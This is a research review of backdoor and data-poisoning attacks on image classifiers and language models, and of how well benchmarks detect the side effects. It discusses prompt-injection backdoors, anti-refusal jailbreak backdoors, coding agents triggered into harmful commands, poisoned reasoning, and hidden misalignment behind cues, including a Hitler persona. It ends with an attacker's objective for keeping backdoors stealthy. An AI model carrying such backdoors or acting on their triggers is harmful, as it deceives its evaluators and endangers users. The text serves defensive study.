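| House numbers | 62.0% | 61.1–64.2% | 75–94% |

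The largest loss was 1.3 points, and 41 of the 48 poisoned results were higher than the control. The higher results aren't good evidence that poison helps, because Zhi and colleagues give only one control figure per dataset for all four ways of choosing images, and that choice alone can change accuracy by about 3 points. The comparison makes a large loss unlikely but can't rule out a small one. It also measures how well the networks adapted to corrupted images after training on some of them, not how they handle a kind of corruption they have never seen.

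### Whether the trigger survives

Corrupting an image can also damage the trigger in it. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested backdoored networks on clean and triggered images with 15 kinds of corruption, at five levels each. Accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate under most corruptions, but the attack's success rate hardly changed under some and collapsed under others.

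One detector uses this difference to find triggered inputs. For each corruption, it records the severity at which the network's predicted label first changes, or 6 if it never does. It then takes the standard deviation of these numbers across corruptions. Suppose a clean image changes label at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 under five corruptions, and a triggered one gives 6, 6, 1, 6 and 2. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 2.2, so the second image looks suspicious. Across seven attacks and five datasets, a random triggered image had about a 94% chance of having a higher standard deviation than a random clean one.

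Liu and colleagues suggest that the network learns a shortcut for the trigger, and that the trigger is fragile under some corruptions. This would explain why corruption affects triggered images differently from clean ones, which the network can recognize from many features at once. They compared triggered and clean images in the same backdoored networks, so the results don't show whether planting the backdoor changed how corruption affects the recognition of clean images.

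Shin and Park's results are harder to interpret because they fine-tuned the networks on corrupted images before measuring attack success. The "ordinary" column in the table gives success rates for networks fine-tuned on uncorrupted images instead.

| Dataset and network | Trigger | Ordinary | Mildest JPEG | Most severe JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Patch | 94.1% | 94.3% | 76.7% |
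| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-B0 | Patch | 86.1% | 59.5% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Invisible | 48.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Patch | 32.7% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | Patch | 27.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The trigger works only if fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor and the trigger survives compression, and these results don't separate the two effects. In the last row, compression may have destroyed the patch, or fine-tuning on compressed images may have failed to reactivate the backdoor. Reactivation more easily explains the third and fourth rows, since JPEG compression is unlikely to make a trigger clearer. Testing each fine-tuned network on both ordinary and corrupted images would separate the effects.

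## Benchmark scores, reasoning and agent tasks in backdoored language models

A language model answers exam questions, solves mathematics problems, writes code and operates software, and a backdoor could damage one of these abilities without affecting the rest. A single test set therefore covers less of what it does than it would for an image classifier, which has one task. Researchers usually check for damage with a few public benchmarks. Scores stay level in some studies, fall in others and sometimes rise, and much of the difference comes from the ordinary fine-tuning that accompanies the poisoning.

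### Scores that stay level

Prompt injection is an attack that hides an instruction in text a model will read, such as a web page. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, planted a backdoor that makes a model ignore the user's request and follow a hidden instruction whenever the trigger surrounds it. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on 100,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the backdoored models scored at most 0.5 points below clean ones.

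MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 1.2 points between two models that are 60% accurate. Given this result, the true loss could be anywhere from zero to about 1.7 points.

The poisoned examples in this attack may have done so little harm because they are nearly as useful for training as the clean ones. Each contains two ordinary instructions and a good answer to one of them. The backdoor changes which instruction the model follows without changing how well it follows it. MMLU could also miss a decline in the quality of long answers, because it mostly measures knowledge from pretraining and requires only a single letter as the answer.

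Souly and colleagues made a closer comparison with their English-to-German backdoor, which they planted in Pythia-6.9B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They started from the checkpoint at step 142,000 of 143,000 and trained for five steps on poisoned data and 995 on clean data. The backdoored model therefore had as much training as the finished public model, which makes the public model an almost exact control.

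Across eight benchmarks, the backdoored model scored between 1.0 points lower and 0.6 points higher than the public model, and the differences averaged almost zero. The largest was the 1.0-point loss on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Souly and colleagues measured a LogiQA score for the public model that was 1.5 points away from its published score, so ordinary differences in testing affected the LogiQA result more than the backdoor did.

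The 995 clean steps may have repaired some early damage. Just after poisoning, Pythia models sometimes also switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected this, and the backdoor itself also weakened. Running the benchmarks right after the five poisoned steps would show whether general ability also fell and recovered.

### Fine-tuning that did more damage than the poison

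Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They tested one model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and another fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, using 100 questions per benchmark.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
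|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that look harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

On ARC Easy, the backdoored model scored 20 points lower than the original, but the model trained without poison scored 45 points lower. Comparing the backdoored model only with the original would therefore wrongly attribute the loss to the backdoor. Refusals of harmless questions rose from 6% in the original to 29% in the model trained without poison. The rate was another 10 points higher in the backdoored model, a difference within sampling error.

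The models lost some accuracy because of the answer format. The fine-tuning data had free-form answers, so the models had trouble replying with just the letter of an option and sometimes explained their answer instead. Souly and colleagues suggest that the backdoored model kept more ability because its training data was more varied.

The study's design makes this plausible, because it normally adds one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example, so a training set with no poison would have no such refusals either. If the control followed this rule, the two training sets differed in 200 examples, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the poison from that of the refusals. A control trained on the refusals but not the poison would separate the two effects.

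The 25-point gap on ARC Easy is too large to be sampling error. The gaps of 13 and 11 points on the other two accuracy tests individually fall just short of statistical significance, but across all three tests the backdoored model answered 198 of 300 questions correctly and the control 149. The two models almost certainly differ in how well they handle such tests. This doesn't show that poisoning improves performance, because the comparison included only one model of each kind, and two clean fine-tuned models can also differ in real ability, as Jordan found with BERT.

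### Truthfulness scores that move both ways

In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues tested general ability with four benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation of a passage), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions that many people answer with a popular misconception). For each type of attack, the backdoored models' average score was within about 2.5 points of the matched controls' average.

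The exception was TruthfulQA, where scores fell for the anti-refusal backdoors and rose for sentiment and entity steering, by up to 10 points. A 10-point shift on one of four benchmarks changes the average by only 2.5 points.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so two equally good models that are about 50% accurate should differ by less than 5 points, apart from any variation between training runs. Chance also wouldn't tend to lower scores for one kind of backdoor and raise them for the others.

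Another possible explanation is that the payload leaks slightly into clean inputs. A model trained to be negative may become slightly more likely to reject any claim, including popular misconceptions, while a model trained to comply may become more likely to accept them. Any leak from the steering backdoors must be subtle, because the strongest ones produced the payload on only 0% to 3% of clean prompts. The anti-refusal backdoors leaked much more in some models. With the strongest of these backdoors and no trigger, the 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45% of harmful requests and the 8-billion one with 23%, but the 7-billion and 70-billion models complied with at most 1%. If leakage is the cause, TruthfulQA scores should have fallen mainly in the 12-billion and 8-billion models.

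The change could also come from the text in the poisoned examples rather than the trigger. Hughes and colleagues took the compliant answers from a public dataset of harmful responses and used Claude to write the answers about Elon Musk. The control models were not trained on either set of answers. Extra training on text by a weaker or stronger writer could change how a model answers factual questions, even without a backdoor.

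Failed backdoors can help tell these explanations apart. Sentiment steering hardly worked in the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, even though both were trained on the negative answers. Their strongest backdoors had success rates of only 5% and 8%. If these models' TruthfulQA scores rose as much as the others', the text is the more likely cause. Another test would be to train the controls on the same number of harmless answers from the same writers.

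### Falling scores in coding agents

Backdoors most clearly reduce performance on long tasks. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and issues commands over many steps, with a program called a harness executing those commands. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two such models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. When the agent reads something containing the trigger, the model issues a harmful command, and the harness executes it.

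The attack first plants the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate worked examples. A short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, is then meant to restore any ability lost during SFT. Syros and colleagues measured ability on clean tasks from TerminalBench-Lite, which has 100 command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problems from Python projects. The figures in brackets leave out runs that hit the time limit.

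| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Original | 31.0 (42.8) | 42.9 (51.8) | – |
| 4B | After SFT | 24.1 (37.9) | 38.1 (49.7) | 94.8% |
| 4B | After reinforcement learning | 35.6 (58.4) | 40.9 (51.1) | 96.2% |
| 9B | Original | 40.9 (51.3) | 54.3 (59.2) | – |
| 9B | After SFT | 35.8 (50.5) | 47.4 (56.9) | 84.1% |
| 9B | After reinforcement learning | 36.5 (57.8) | 47.3 (57.9) | 83.8% |

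Both models got worse on both benchmarks after SFT. The losses on TerminalBench-Lite alone would not be convincing, because sampling error on 100 tasks can produce a gap of about 13 points. The timeouts on SWE-bench Verified are stronger evidence. They rose from 103 to 137 runs for the 4B model and from 46 to 92 for the 9B model.

Timeouts explain much of the damage. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9B model's score fell by 6.9 points overall but by only 2.3 points among the runs that finished. If the additional runs that timed out would otherwise have succeeded at the usual rate, they account for roughly three-quarters of the loss.

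#### Poison or ordinary fine-tuning?

Syros and colleagues write that measuring performance before and after poisoning lets them attribute any loss to the attack. This is fair for the attack as a whole, but without a control model fine-tuned the same way on clean data, they can't separate the effect of the poison from that of supervised fine-tuning.

SFT appears to have done most of the damage. Syros and colleagues cite an earlier study, the source of many of their tasks, in which fine-tuning coding models of similar size on clean data lowered scores by about five points. The four losses in the table average 5.9 points, so if clean fine-tuning caused a five-point loss here too, the poison would account for only about one point. This estimate is rough because the earlier study trained its models differently.

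Syros and colleagues suspect that the small models timed out because they learned to reason at length from the worked examples, which came from a much larger model with 122 billion parameters. Clean examples from that model would have the same effect, so the poison may not be the cause. The kind of backdoor planted in both models had a measured false-trigger rate of 0%, so the payload wasn't causing the timeouts either.

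A change of harness may have contributed too. The worked examples came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, but the benchmarks ran in a different one, Terminus 2. Training on one harness's tools and conventions may have made the models worse at using another's. The reinforcement learning used Terminus 2, so some of the later recovery could come from renewed practice with it. Running the benchmarks in Claude Code would test this.

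#### How complete the recovery was

Reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's score on TerminalBench-Lite above the original's and recovered more than half of its loss on SWE-bench Verified. The 9B model gained only 0.7 points on TerminalBench-Lite and none on SWE-bench Verified, where it stayed 7 points below the original.

Leaving out timeouts makes the recovery look better, but it favors slow models. Hard tasks probably time out more often, so a model with many timeouts is scored on easier tasks. After reinforcement learning, the 4B model scored 58.4 on the TerminalBench-Lite runs that finished but only 35.6 overall, so at least 39 of its 100 runs must have timed out. The original model had 32 timeouts and scored 42.8 on its finished runs, so the two scores for finished runs cover different sets of tasks.

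The original model is also the wrong baseline for measuring the backdoor's damage after this stage. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks can improve a clean model too, so a clean model given the same two stages of training might have scored higher than any in the table. The 4B result shows that extra training can outweigh the damage, but it doesn't show that the damage is gone. The backdoor survived in both models, and its success rate changed by less than two points in each.

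### Scores that rise

An attacker can also aim to raise a benchmark score. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, consider an attacker who publishes a benchmark, or training data advertised as improving results on one. Developers who want a higher score have a reason to train on the data, which also plants the backdoor in their model.

Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B on MMLU questions, tweet sentiment classification, and FalseReject, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests about sensitive topics. They tried five scenarios for each model and task, and scores rose in all 30 cases, by 2 to 53 points. Attack success ranged from 82% to 100%.

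The simplest reason benchmark scores can rise after poisoning is that most of the training data is clean and teaches the task. When the attacker poisoned only the training data and not the benchmark, MMLU scores rose by 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Gemma, and tweet scores rose by 17 and 21. Scores rose much further when the developer trained on the benchmark's own test questions, since the model could memorize the answers. They also approached 100% on MMLU and tweets when the attacker controlled both the training and test sets and worded each instruction to give away the answer.

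The backdoor can raise the score directly if the benchmark's answer key counts the payload as correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions contain the trigger, and the key lists the attacker's wrong answer for each. Two equally capable models, one clean and one backdoored, each get 570 of the other 950 questions right. The clean model matches the key on perhaps 5 of the 50 and scores 57.5%, while the backdoored model matches it on all 50 and scores 62%.

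This direct effect can't exceed the share of questions with the trigger, which was 5% for MMLU and 10% for tweets. When the developer trained directly on those poisoned tests, scores rose by 40 to 53 points, so most of the gain came from memorized answers.

A backdoor can lower a score in the same way. In the FalseReject experiments, the payload was to refuse harmless requests about two topics, but the benchmark rewards answering such requests. Qwen's score rose by 37 points on a test that left out the two topics and by 22 on one that included them. The tests and training data also differed in other ways, so these refusals may explain only part of the gap.

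These gains don't show that poison makes a model more capable, because none was measured against a matched clean control. For MMLU and tweets, the poisoned models were compared with models that had no extra training, and for FalseReject, with models fine-tuned on general data. Wu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

Two further results suggest that the poison itself reduces the gain or has no effect on it. When Wu and colleagues raised the poison rate for Qwen and left the benchmark unmodified, the gain shrank on all three tasks. They also tried preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two answers, and the model with the weaker backdoor gained more. The helpfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B rose by 18.3 points with a backdoor that worked only 7% of the time, while that of Pythia-2.8B rose by 1.0 point with one that worked 30% of the time. A developer who trained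 on the same data without the poison would probably do at least as well on an unmodified benchmark, so the backdoor can cause a small loss even when the score rises.

### Poisoned reasoning

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An attacker can poison only this reasoning in the training examples, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, did this to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the poisoned examples, the reasoning starts on one problem and drifts to another. The trigger is the problem itself, however the user words it.

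The experiment compared nine versions of the model, each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of careful reasoning plus 30 to 210 poisoned ones, with a version trained without poisoned examples. The benchmarks were AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA-diamond (advanced science) and a set of problems from MATH.

| Test | Problems | Without poison | Range of nine poisoned models | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
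| AIME24 | 30 | 43.3% | 23.3–36.6% | 32.2% |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 54.0% | 54.5–59.1% | 56.3% |
| MATH | 500 | 89.0% | 87.2–90.8% | 88.6% |

All nine poisoned models did worse than the control on AIME24 and better on GPQA-diamond. The lower AIME24 scores may not reflect damage to hard reasoning. Both patterns could arise by chance, because all nine comparisons use the same control, as in the traffic-sign experiment. AIME24 also has very few problems. The control solved 13, and the poisoned models solved just under 10 on average.

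The number of poisoned examples made no clear difference either. The model with the fewest scored 30.0% on AIME24, and those with the most scored 33.3%. The backdoor never appeared in 400 test runs of the model with the fewest, so a working backdoor can't explain that model's low score. Training several clean controls would show whether the clean model's 43.3% was high by chance.

The backdoor affected the model's reasoning more than its answers. With the largest dose, the reasoning ended on the wrong problem in 64% of test runs, but the final answer addressed the wrong problem in only 14%. The model answered correctly in 68% of runs, compared with 73% with the smallest dose, a difference within sampling error.

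Foerster and colleagues give two reasons. The model sometimes detects the mismatch and returns to the original problem. More often, it writes an answer that doesn't depend on its reasoning. The training data encourages this because each poisoned example pairs misdirected reasoning with the unchanged answer to the original problem. The model can fit both by learning to answer without using that reasoning.

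Planting a backdoor may weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its answers, a side effect that benchmarks of final answers can't detect. Foerster and colleagues saw cases in which the model reached the right result in its reasoning and then gave a wrong answer. If the link also weakened on clean problems, the written reasoning would become a worse guide to how the model reaches its answers, even with accuracy unchanged. To measure this, researchers could insert an error into the reasoning on clean problems and check whether the error changes a poisoned model's answers less often than a control model's.

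The model also drifted to problems the attacker had not chosen. In one set of experiments, the poisoned data linked factorials to products of Fibonacci, Lucas and Mersenne numbers. The model sometimes switched to Fermat or Catalan numbers instead, or produced a new problem that mixed several of these.

### False facts without a trigger

Unlike a backdoor, the poisoning in *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) has no trigger. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on short texts about 52 facts. Some of the texts gave a false version of a fact, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal.

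When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly steady, so false answers mostly replaced true ones.

These models have no backdoor, because anyone who asks the question may get the false answer. Besides the errors the attacker wanted on the chosen facts, Churina and colleagues found that the poisoned models were worse at commonsense reasoning than unpoisoned models trained for the same length of time. Scores on alignment benchmarks were largely the same for both.

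Without a trigger, a model trained on both true and false texts about the same question has no cue in the input for which to follow. This makes harm to ordinary answers much harder to avoid, but the harm might still not show up in a general benchmark score. If MMLU had one question on each of the 52 items, a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.4 points.

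## Helpfulness and refusals when no trigger is present

A backdoored language model can keep its benchmark scores and still give users worse responses. Multiple-choice exams such as ARC and MMLU contain no requests that the model should refuse, and one-letter answers can't show whether its full replies are useful, evasive or dangerous.

Three kinds of test measure helpfulness and refusals more directly. In a test of judged helpfulness, a person or another model rates whole replies. A test of over-refusal counts how often the model turns down harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. A test of harmful compliance counts how often it answers requests it should refuse. Any one of these can mislead on its own, because a model can avoid all harmful compliance by refusing everything, or all over-refusal by answering everything. Each test also needs a matched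 control model trained without poison, because over-refusal rose even without poison in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

### Compliance with harmful requests

For the strongest anti-refusal backdoor in each of ToxScreen's six models, Hughes and colleagues report how often the model complied with harmful requests:

| Model size (parameters) | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
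| 1 billion | 11% | 38% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 1% | 64% |
| 8 billion | 23% | 82% |
| 12 billion | 45% | 79% |
| 70 billion | 0% | 40% |

The trigger added only 34 points in the 12-billion-parameter model and 9 points in the 4-billion-parameter model. The 9-point increase is within sampling error for a test of 100 prompts.

The untriggered rates that Hughes and colleagues label "clean" come from the backdoored models. They also trained matched clean controls but don't report how often those complied. They write that untriggered rates generally stayed close to a clean model's, except for the refusal backdoors in the 8-billion and 12-billion-parameter models. The poison therefore probably caused part of the 23% and 45% compliance rates, but how much is unknown. The 11% and 13% in the two smallest models may be ordinary for models of that size.

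This kind of leak can occur because the backdoored model, unlike its control, trains on answers to harmful requests. Requests with and without the trigger often differ by only a word or two, so learning to answer those with it also makes the model more likely to answer those without it. The refusals in the training data counteract this effect, but apparently not enough in these two models. These models also had the highest success rates with the trigger, but the 7-billion-parameter model reached 64% with almost no leak, so a fairly strong backdoor doesn't have to weaken ordinary refusals.

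### Weakness to other jailbreaks

Some damage to refusals appears only when a user adds extra text to the request. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens and added each one to about 150 prompts, in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. The median token made one Llama-3.1-8B model with a refusal backdoor comply with 53% of harmful requests.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the 23% in the table. The token search used a refusal classifier, while the main results used one that checks whether the reply carries out the harmful request. The planted trigger also scored higher in the search (97%) than the strongest backdoor in the table (82%).

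Hughes and colleagues ran the same search on clean controls and plotted the results, but they don't give a median. In a forum post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that their backdoored models are significantly more susceptible to regular jailbreaks. The weakness therefore seems to be a real side effect, although fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless, which may explain some of the 53%.

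Random tokens may make the model comply with harmful requests because the harmful answers in the training data left its refusals so fragile that almost any odd addition overrides them. Alternatively, the model may have learned a looser trigger than the attacker intended, such as "an extra word at the end", because the clean examples had nothing in that position.

For refusal backdoors, the coupling measurements described earlier support the fragility explanation, because most successful random tokens didn't affect the refusal weights the way planted triggers did.

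A loose trigger is a better explanation than fragile refusals for a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful prompts "safe" when a trigger is present. About 97% of random tokens flipped its label, but the strongest backdoor of this kind in Qwen3-4B mislabeled only 1% of harmful prompts without the trigger. If both figures describe the same model, almost any extra token sets off its backdoor. Moving the random token to another position would help tell the two explanations apart, since fragile refusals should fail wherever the token appears.

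### High-quality backdoors or undeployable models?

In the paper, Hughes and colleagues call their backdoors high-quality because the backdoors have high success rates, work on harmful requests unlike those in the training data, and preserve performance on clean tasks. In the forum post, they write that simple ways of planting a backdoor often "fry the models" so badly that nobody would deploy them.

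The two verdicts rest on different standards. In the paper, preserving clean performance means keeping accuracy on benchmarks such as ARC, which a loss of refusals doesn't affect. In the post, a good backdoor must also preserve reasonable behavior, and a model that answers 45% of harmful requests clearly doesn't. The paper makes the same point in passing when it notes that a defender who saw how often the 8-billion- and 12-billion-parameter models answer harmful requests without the trigger would decide not to deploy them.

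The backdoors in the benchmark vary too much for either "high-quality" or "undeployable" to describe them all. Those two refusal backdoors were not high-quality, and neither were the ones that hardly worked, such as sentiment steering in the 70-billion-parameter model. But "undeployable" is too harsh for most of the steering backdoors, the strongest of which rarely produced the payload without the trigger. The post also counts shifts in TruthfulQA scores as damage, but a change of a few points, sometimes upward, would hardly stop a company from using a model, though weakness to jailbreaks might if the company tested for it.

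### False-trigger rates in other jailbreak backdoors

How well a backdoor works is a poor guide to how much it damages ordinary refusals. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, compared their own attack with four others on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests:

| Attack | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
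| None (original model) | – | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.2% | 3.4% |
| Long trigger | 97.1% | 1.4% |
| JailbreakLoRA, first variant | 42.3% | 53.4% |
| JailbreakLoRA, second variant | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' own | 98.6% | 1.4% |

Four of the five attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, but their false-trigger rates ranged from 1.4% to 98.1%. Both JailbreakLoRA models complied more often without the trigger than with it, one slightly and the other clearly. They had lost many or nearly all of their refusals, and the trigger made no useful difference.

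Zhang and colleagues re-ran the competing attacks themselves, so some may have performed worse than they would have if their designers had tuned them. But the second JailbreakLoRA variant also had a high false-trigger rate on Qwen3.5-9B, so the result isn't limited to one model.

The small rates are harder to interpret. They are consistent with a test set of 208 requests, where 1.4% would be three replies and 3.4% would be seven. If a backdoor had no effect on refusals, three changed replies would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, and seven would about one time in 64. So the ordinary fine-tuning attack, with seven changed replies, probably did some damage, while the results for the long trigger and for Zhang and colleagues' own attack are compatible with no damage. Even the seven changes may not be due to the poison, because the comparison is with the original model,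 not one fine-tuned on clean data.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a higher rate of unsafe replies without the trigger in a smaller model, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Once the backdoor was well established, the model gave unsafe replies to about 80% of harmful requests with the trigger and to fewer than 15% without it. They tested only requests that the original model had refused, so the original model's rate was necessarily zero. Some of the increase could come from ordinary fine-tuning, or from requests that the original model would have answered on another try.

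Their results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, show that a fine-tuned model can refuse less often even if the backdoor itself does no harm. GPT-3.5 produced almost no harmful content with the trigger, but after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples it gave harmful replies to about 15% of requests without the trigger. That rate fell close to zero with 2,500 examples and the same amount of poisoned data. The additional ordinary data may have diluted the effect of the poisoned data, but OpenAI's service also chose the learning rate partly by dataset size, so a lower learning rate may have contributed to the drop.

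### Helpfulness after poisoned feedback

Developers often train chatbots on human comparisons of two replies to the same prompt. An attacker who supplies some of these comparisons can plant a backdoor.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, used such backdoors to make models less helpful when a trigger is present. To check for changes without the trigger, they had a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human ratings, score the replies. They then calculated

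$$\text{stealth}=100-\big|r_{\text{no trigger}}-r_{\text{clean}}\big|$$

Here $r_{\text{no trigger}}$ is the backdoored model's average helpfulness on prompts without the trigger, in points out of 100, and $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the average for a matched clean control.

On the UltraFeedback dataset, the helpfulness of all 21 backdoored models stayed within 0.9 points of their controls without the trigger, while it fell by 21 to 58 points with the trigger. The side effects were much larger on the HH-RLHF dataset, where Fu and colleagues backdoored Llama-2-7B using five preference-learning algorithms. Without the trigger, the model's helpfulness differed from the control's by 8.5 to 21.4 points. With the trigger it fell by 30 to 38 points, so the change on clean prompts was between a quarter and nearly three-quarters as large as the drop on triggered ones.

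The choice of model can't explain the difference. With the same algorithm, Llama-2-7B differed from its control by 0.2 points on UltraFeedback and 12.3 points on HH-RLHF. A more likely cause is something about HH-RLHF or the way Fu and colleagues poisoned it.

The stealth score uses the absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether the HH-RLHF models became more or less helpful. It also compares averages, so gains on some prompts can cancel out losses on others. Fu and colleagues scored each backdoor only on the quality it targeted, so the scores wouldn't show whether a backdoor that makes a model less truthful also reduces its helpfulness on clean prompts.

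#### Replies that are harmless and useless

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured harmlessness on clean prompts but not helpfulness. They planted backdoors that make models with 7 or 13 billion parameters comply with harmful requests, using poison rates of up to 10%. A reward model trained on clean data then scored replies to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. As the poison rate rose, the average score without the trigger stayed about the same, and they concluded that the attack preserved harmlessness.

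In the published samples, both models trained at a 10% poison rate answer one harmful request after another with only "...". An ellipsis is harmless, so it scores as well on harmlessness as a clear refusal that explains the problem or suggests a safer course.

The poison may not have caused these poor replies. Models trained without it often answered the same requests with "Sorry, what?", which isn't much better. Rando and Tramèr used only comparisons about harmlessness in the final stages of training, and they warn that this kind of training is brittle and can produce very short, uninformative replies. They also trained a model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, at a 3% poison rate, to test whether the backdoor would spread to new prompts more easily, and found that it didn't. Comparing that model's replies to ordinary requests with those of a clean control would have shown whether the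 attack made it less helpful.

### Broad misbehavior behind a cue

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. An attacker who wants a backdoor that produces only insecure code may therefore get a model that misbehaves much more widely. If the extra misbehavior also needs a trigger, ordinary tests won't reveal it.

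In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model's misalignment can stay mostly hidden under ordinary questioning even when nobody chooses a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they asked the questions normally, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

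Telling the models to format their answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure-code examples, changed the results. With only 20% insecure code in the training mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The bad behavior was as broad as before and not limited to code.

Multiple-choice tests can miss misaligned behavior completely. In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes for other dishes. The fine-tuned model was as accurate as the original on TruthfulQA and gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

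Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples either by changing its behavior everywhere or by changing it only in contexts like those examples. Harmless training data discourages the general change because it shows the model behaving well in other contexts. It has much less effect on the specific change if it lacks the cue that marks the bad examples' context. Clean examples help limit a planted backdoor to inputs containing its trigger in the same way.

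Another model had a planted trigger, an unusual formatting instruction. Its training data included a small set of harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the questions paired with those answers all used the instruction. The model behaved normally unless the instruction was present. When it was, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned.

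#### Does the cue contain the damage?

Further clean training largely removes the misbehavior for users who never produce the cue. The rates on ordinary questions were close to zero. It can also reduce the misbehavior that the cue brings out. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then trained it on 10,000 harmless conversations. After that, only 0.41% of its answers with the Python cue were misaligned, or about ten out of 2,400. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

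But the remaining damage is easy to overlook and can reach many people if the cue is common. Suppose 5% of requests ask for an answer as a Python string, and 22% of the replies to those are misaligned. The overall rate is then at least 1.1%, nearly three times the highest rate measured for GPT-4o on the ordinary questions. A planted trigger such as a random string would expose far fewer people, but anyone who learned it could elicit all of the misbehavior, not just the payload.

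The cue may also be broader than expected. In a further test with the Hitler data, Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" during training, to discourage the model from taking on the persona at other times. This usually worked when they left the instruction out. But when they put it back, the model claimed to be Hitler in nearly all replies, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona. The results varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded instruction produced a much narrower cue.

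How much misbehavior stays hidden also depends on the model. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 models were trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When a question used similar classroom language, these models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while controls trained on secure code gave almost none. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. People who know the training data can test for such cues, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that anyone else is unlikely to guess them.

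## Attack designs that limit side effects, and what they cost

An attacker who wants to avoid side effects has to produce the payload on the intended triggered inputs while staying close to a reference model on all others. With $T$ again the set of intended triggered inputs, this is a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in T}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\text{payload})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\notin T}\big[D(f_\theta(x),f_{\text{ref}}(x))\big]\le\varepsilon$$

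$D$ measures how far the backdoored model is from the reference, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference the attacker will tolerate. Attackers usually turn the constraint into a penalty by adding a multiple of $D$ to the training loss. A larger multiple keeps the model closer to the reference but can weaken the backdoor. (Some attackers repair the damage afterwards instead, as with the reinforcement learning used on coding agents.)

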